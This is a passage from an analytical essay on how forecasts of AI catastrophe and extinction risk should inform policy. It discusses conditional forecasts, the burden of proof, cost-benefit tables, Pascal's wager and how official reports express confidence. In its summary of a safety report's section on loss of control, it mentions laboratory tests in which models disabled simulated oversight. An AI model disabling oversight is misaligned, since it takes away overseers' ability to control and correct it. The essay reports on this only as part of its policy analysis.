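The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of such an event by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

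The superforecasters are more pessimistic than the experts here, although in 2022 they gave a much lower estimate for catastrophe. The two results are compatible because a single airliner crash could kill the 50 people required here, while a catastrophe would kill about 800 million. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether early disasters would lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen. They may get some evidence on that soon, since the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

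### Why a conditional gap is not an effect

A conditional forecast is based on everything a person would expect in a world where the condition holds, including things that the condition didn't cause. The difference between 2% and 10% therefore may not equal the risk that rapid progress adds, and the forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight percentage points.

Suppose AI turns out to be either alarming or tame, with equal probability. Without a safety law, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is alarming and 2% if it is tame, and the law would halve either figure. Legislators have an 80% chance of passing it if AI is alarming and a 10% chance if it is tame. A forecaster who knows all this should say:

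- Risk if the law passes: 8/9 × 10% + 1/9 × 1% = 9%
- Risk if it doesn't: 2/11 × 20% + 9/11 × 2% ≈ 5.3%

Even if a law would halve the risk of extinction from AI in every scenario, forecasters could estimate a higher risk if it passes than if it fails, because its passage would be a sign that AI is alarming.

The adversarial collaboration ran into this problem with economic growth. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried if AI-era growth exceeded 15% in some year before 2070, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some of the eight argued that such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI. They were treating growth as evidence, and most participants seem to have answered the crux questions that way.

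In LEAP's cybercrime forecasts, the median expert expected Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Advances after 2026 can't increase losses in 2026. Faster progress during 2026 may explain some of the difference, but some probably reflects what rapid progress through 2030 would imply about how capable AI already was.

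The same caution applies to forecasts of AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. If rapid progress is more likely in a world that is already getting richer, AI would account for less of the difference between the two forecasts.

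Faster progress probably causes some of the gap in catastrophe risk, since the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that it leaves society less time to adapt. To estimate how much, the institute could ask about a deliberate change, as Karger and colleagues did with Covid-19 policies. For example, it could ask about an enforceable treaty that slows AI from a given date and leaves everything else as it was on that date.

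## How much weight a risk estimate should carry in public decisions

A government considering such a treaty would have to decide long before anyone could score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should leave estimates of extinction risk out of the decision. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept this kind of forecasting as an academic activity and allow that it may help companies. They object to it as a basis for public policy, and their reason has as much to do with political legitimacy as with accuracy. The argument runs as follows:

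1. A government that limits people's freedom or imposes serious costs on them owes them reasons they can assess. It shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. If the reason is a probability, the government must be able to explain the probability, and it has to get that explanation from the forecaster.
3. Nobody can give such an explanation for a probability of AI extinction, because there is no agreed dataset or model behind it.
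4. These probabilities therefore should not justify costly measures.

Their example is a law restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The law would mostly hurt people and companies that expected to benefit from those models. Someone whose business it ruined could fairly ask why, and "experts put the risk at 10%" would be a poor answer if the experts couldn't explain that figure.

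Taken literally, the first premise is too strict. Reasonable economists reject the forecasts behind many interest-rate decisions, and few people conclude that central banks act illegitimately. But outsiders can inspect how a central bank makes its forecasts and check how accurate earlier ones were. The premise is more plausible if it is read as requiring reasons that people can examine, whether or not they agree with them.

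On that reading, the argument is strong against a law supported mainly by a survey median, but much weaker if the law's supporters can make their case without a number. For open models, they could cite *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which explains that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Voters would still have to judge how likely a disaster is, but they wouldn't have to take someone else's estimate of 10% on trust.

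### Permission is also a decision

A government that lets companies build superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, including people who will never use it. It does so because it believes the risk is acceptable, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Holding governments more responsible for what they forbid than for what they permit is a good principle when people endanger only themselves, but not when they endanger others. A city would not let a company store explosives beside a school just because the parents could not calculate the chance of an explosion.

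Uncertainty about the risk also doesn't justify assuming that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Restricting AI could itself do great harm, for instance by delaying new medicines, so the reply doesn't establish that governments should do it. But it does mean that they can't avoid the question by calling the risk unknowable.

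People who decline to state a probability often still rely on one when making a decision. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives no p(doom), but advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI. That advice depends on the claim that superintelligence is remote. The paper bases this claim partly on the view that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, which METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic has since undercut. The advice may still be right, but without a stated probability, readers can't tell how much the new evidence should change it.

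Officials' unstated probabilities are unlikely to be accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Nobody can correct a judgment this way unless the person making it states it.

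Still, a decision doesn't always reveal a probability. A minister may reject a law because she thinks it wouldn't work, whatever the risk. Even if she rejects it because the risk seems too small, this shows only that her estimate is below some level.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. Drug regulators do the opposite and make a company show that its medicine is safe before selling it. Neither approach settles the matter for AI, because neither side can currently prove its case, so whichever side has to meet a strict burden of proof will lose.

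A burden of proof is a rule for what to do while the evidence is inconclusive, so it should depend on which mistake is worse. Let *H* be the harm of acting when there is no danger, and *D* the harm that acting prevents when there is. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of danger, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If jurors take that ratio literally, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and they should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, if failing to act on a risk is a thousand times worse than acting needlessly, the threshold for acting is a probability of about 0.1%.

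A single standard of proof for all AI policy is hard to defend. Requiring companies to report accidents imposes only a small burden, so it needs little proof, while a ban on training larger models needs much more. Reversibility also matters because extinction, unlike a pause, can't be undone. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

The duty to produce evidence is easier to assign. AI companies hold most of the information about their models and, as Bengio and colleagues observe, have incentives to keep it proprietary. Governments can require companies to disclose this information without requiring proof that extinction is impossible.

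### When the estimate changes the choice

An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI extinction would kill 8 billion people, and governments acting together value each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators use. The loss is then $8,000 trillion. A measure's expected benefit is that loss multiplied by the probability of extinction and by the share of the risk that the measure removes.

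The table applies this to three invented measures. The costs include whatever benefits of AI people would have to give up.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit if risk is 0.01% | Benefit if risk is 1% | Benefit if risk is 10% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $5 billion | 1% | $8 billion | $800 billion | $8 trillion | 0.006% |
| Licensing of developers | $1 trillion | 10% | $80 billion | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | 0.125% |
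| Ten-year halt | $100 trillion | 50% | $400 billion | $40 trillion | $400 trillion | 2.5% |

Testing is worthwhile at all three estimates, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand could all vote for it. Licensing is worthwhile at 1% and 10%, but not at 0.01%. Only the case for a halt depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that accepting even a 1% risk would commit governments to vastly more spending and to considering a halt to AI development. In this example, a 1% risk justifies the spending but not the halt. But that result depends heavily on the assumptions. If governments valued each life at $10 million, the halt would break even at a risk of 0.25%. If the halt removed only 5% of the risk because some countries ignored it, it would break even at 25%. And if restrictions increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher p(doom)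 makes the halt look worse. A measure's effect on the risk can therefore matter more than the probability of extinction, but forecasters have studied that effect much less.

Brookings is also right that public money is limited, so a measure that passes a cost-benefit test can still be a poor use of it. If a malaria program can save a life for $5,000, then $5 billion would save a million lives, worth $1 trillion at the same value per life. Testing would match that only if the extinction risk were at least 1.25%.

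### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is improbable, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about extinction. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, it can be so large that even the smallest probability of extinction outweighs every other concern.

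The probability matters only if the loss is finite, since 1% of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite. At a risk of one in a billion, the testing program in the table would cost $5 billion and have an expected benefit of $80,000. Justifying it would require valuing the loss more than 60,000 times as highly, perhaps by including future generations. At a risk of 1%, the program's expected benefit is 160 times its cost, even if only people alive today count.

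Another problem with acting on tiny probabilities is that equally small ones may favor the opposite action. Critics of Pascal's wager pointed out long ago that a different god might punish belief, and nobody can show that this is less likely than a god who rewards it. Similarly, someone who acts on a one-in-a-billion chance that AI causes extinction has to consider equally remote chances that stopping AI causes it, for example by leaving humanity unable to deflect a comet. A 1% risk is less likely to be offset by an equal risk from stopping AI, though AI might well reduce some other dangers.

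The objection does have force if the 1% is only a guess and the true risk might be one in a billion. But a person who gives even a one in ten chance to the risk being 10% already has an overall estimate of at least 1%. To get down to one in a billion, she would have to be almost certain that every argument for danger fails. Astronomers have evidence that strong about asteroids, and nobody has it about AI. (This doesn't make 1% correct.)

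### Ranges instead of a single number

A government could admit that it doesn't know the probability and use a range, such as 0.01% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, which seems to avoid the dispute.

Suppose governments can choose only one of the three measures. If they insist on a policy that is worth its cost everywhere in the range, they must choose testing. But they could also compare the possible regret from each choice, meaning how much worse it could turn out than the best available one. If they choose testing and the risk is 10%, they are about $292 trillion worse off than with the halt. If they choose the halt and the risk is 0.01%, they are about $100 trillion worse off than with testing. The largest possible regret for licensing is $221 trillion. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore choose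 the halt.

Both rules are respectable, but they lead to opposite policies when applied to the same range. Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible amounts to deciding as if the lowest estimate were true. The regret rule depends on the highest and lowest estimates, which forecasters can support least. A range reflects people's ignorance more accurately than a single number does, but someone still has to judge how plausible each part of it is.

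### Probability and confidence

Two people can give the same probability with very different grounds for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate a probability from confidence in it, and divide confidence into three dimensions:

- **Reliability of available evidence:** how far the judgment depends on evidence about the case, as opposed to what the analyst believed beforehand.
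- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely informed people could differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the judgment would probably change with further study, given the time and money available. An analyst who expects little change has more confidence in this sense.

Two decisions by American presidents show why the last of these matters. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was for military use, but they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons program. CIA director Michael Hayden gave President Bush that assessment with low confidence, and Bush decided against a strike. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama ordered the raid, although the evidence was less reliable than at al-Kibar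 and the analysts disagreed more. The analysts had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left if Obama had waited. Bush could wait because the Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI have low reliability because they depend heavily on what people believed before they looked at the evidence. The range of opinion is also very wide. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor cite reliability and the range of opinion against the forecasts but don't discuss responsiveness.

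Responsiveness is harder to judge. The forecasters barely changed their estimates after months of argument in 2022 and 2023, so another debate would probably change little, though observing how more capable systems behave might change a lot. If superintelligence is decades away, governments are in Bush's position and can gain by waiting, but they are closer to Obama's if it arrives before the evidence does. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

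In classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect how much a 1% risk counts, whether the estimate comes from a century of records or a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that many people think public policy shouldn't cause harm without concrete justification, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. But Friedman and Zeckhauser also apply this principle to drug approvals, where permitting something would cause the harm. The principle therefore supports demanding evidence from those who would permit something as well as from those who would restrict it.

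They also tested whether officials use these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals three scenarios, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varying the probability and each kind of confidence. Respondents were most willing to delay when analysts said their assessment could change with further study, averaging 5.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to help, the average was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. Respondents handled this abstract information sensibly, but the hostage scenario used probabilities of 60% and 75%, and officials may handle a 1% chance of extinction less well.

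### How official reports describe disagreement

Climate scientists already report their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Authors express confidence in words, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They express likelihood as a probability, using calibrated terms such as "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. In the report that followed, a likelihood term normally implied high confidence in the finding.

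In an IPCC-style summary of extinction risk from AI, the evidence would therefore be rated as limited and agreement as low, probably with no likelihood given at all. Bengio and colleagues do something similar for loss of control, without using the IPCC's formal scales. Their report drew on over 100 experts, with Hinton and Narayanan among its senior advisers and Kapoor among its writers, so it had to be acceptable to people who disagree sharply.

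In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because they would be so severe. They trace the disagreement to differing views on what future AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy it. They review the evidence on each question. In laboratory tests, for example, models have disabled simulated oversight, but they judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They conclude that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and give no probability in the section.

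This description tells readers more about why experts disagree than a median would. But "uncertain likelihood" fits both 0.01% and 50%, and "some experts" could mean three people or half the field, so a policymaker couldn't use the description to choose between the measures in the table. The report could have included the range of experts' estimates, labeled as low confidence. It uses forecasts elsewhere, including work with the Forecasting Research Institute on what AI might be able to do by 2030.

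A newer panel, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reveals less about disagreement among its members. Bengio co-chairs this panel and chairs the other report, so the two are not fully independent. The panel's 40 members write in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They describe the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full, so readers can't tell who doubts which sentence. American intelligence agencies were more open in their 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which included the State Department's dissent about what some aluminum tubes were for. The UN panel could print dissents in its first comprehensive report, which the UN (2026) expects in 2027.

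### What people hear when an expert says 10%

Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. If doom means extinction, that is an expected 1.2 billion deaths. She may have been comparing herself with people who say 50%, or using "doom" to mean something milder. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to argue that quantification adds little. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer blunt statements in words, like the one the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, although they disagree with what it says.

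But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she saw a 15% chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit near 0.015%. That disagreement is hard to express without numbers. The IPCC's vocabulary can also hide how large a risk is. It would label a 9% chance of extinction "very unlikely", which most people would find reassuring.

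It is less clear whether numbers mislead decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that experts often defend vague language by saying that precision could bias decision makers, but that researchers have rarely tested this claim rigorously.

A researcher who believes that her work has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a strong duty to tell the people it might kill, and a duty not to let them mistake a guess for a measurement. She can do both by explaining how she reached the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to clearly explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. They go too far when they say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' answers, since even those surveys show how widespread concern is among them.

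The researcher could say that she puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at about 10%, that she could imagine defending anything from 1% to 30%, and that this is a judgment rather than a calculation. She could add that she assumes governments do no more than they do now, and name a finding that would halve her estimate. This takes four sentences instead of one, and journalists may still quote only the 10%. But a legislator who heard all of it could see that the licensing law in the table would be worth its cost anywhere in her range, while the ten-year halt would not be worth its cost if the risk were 1%.
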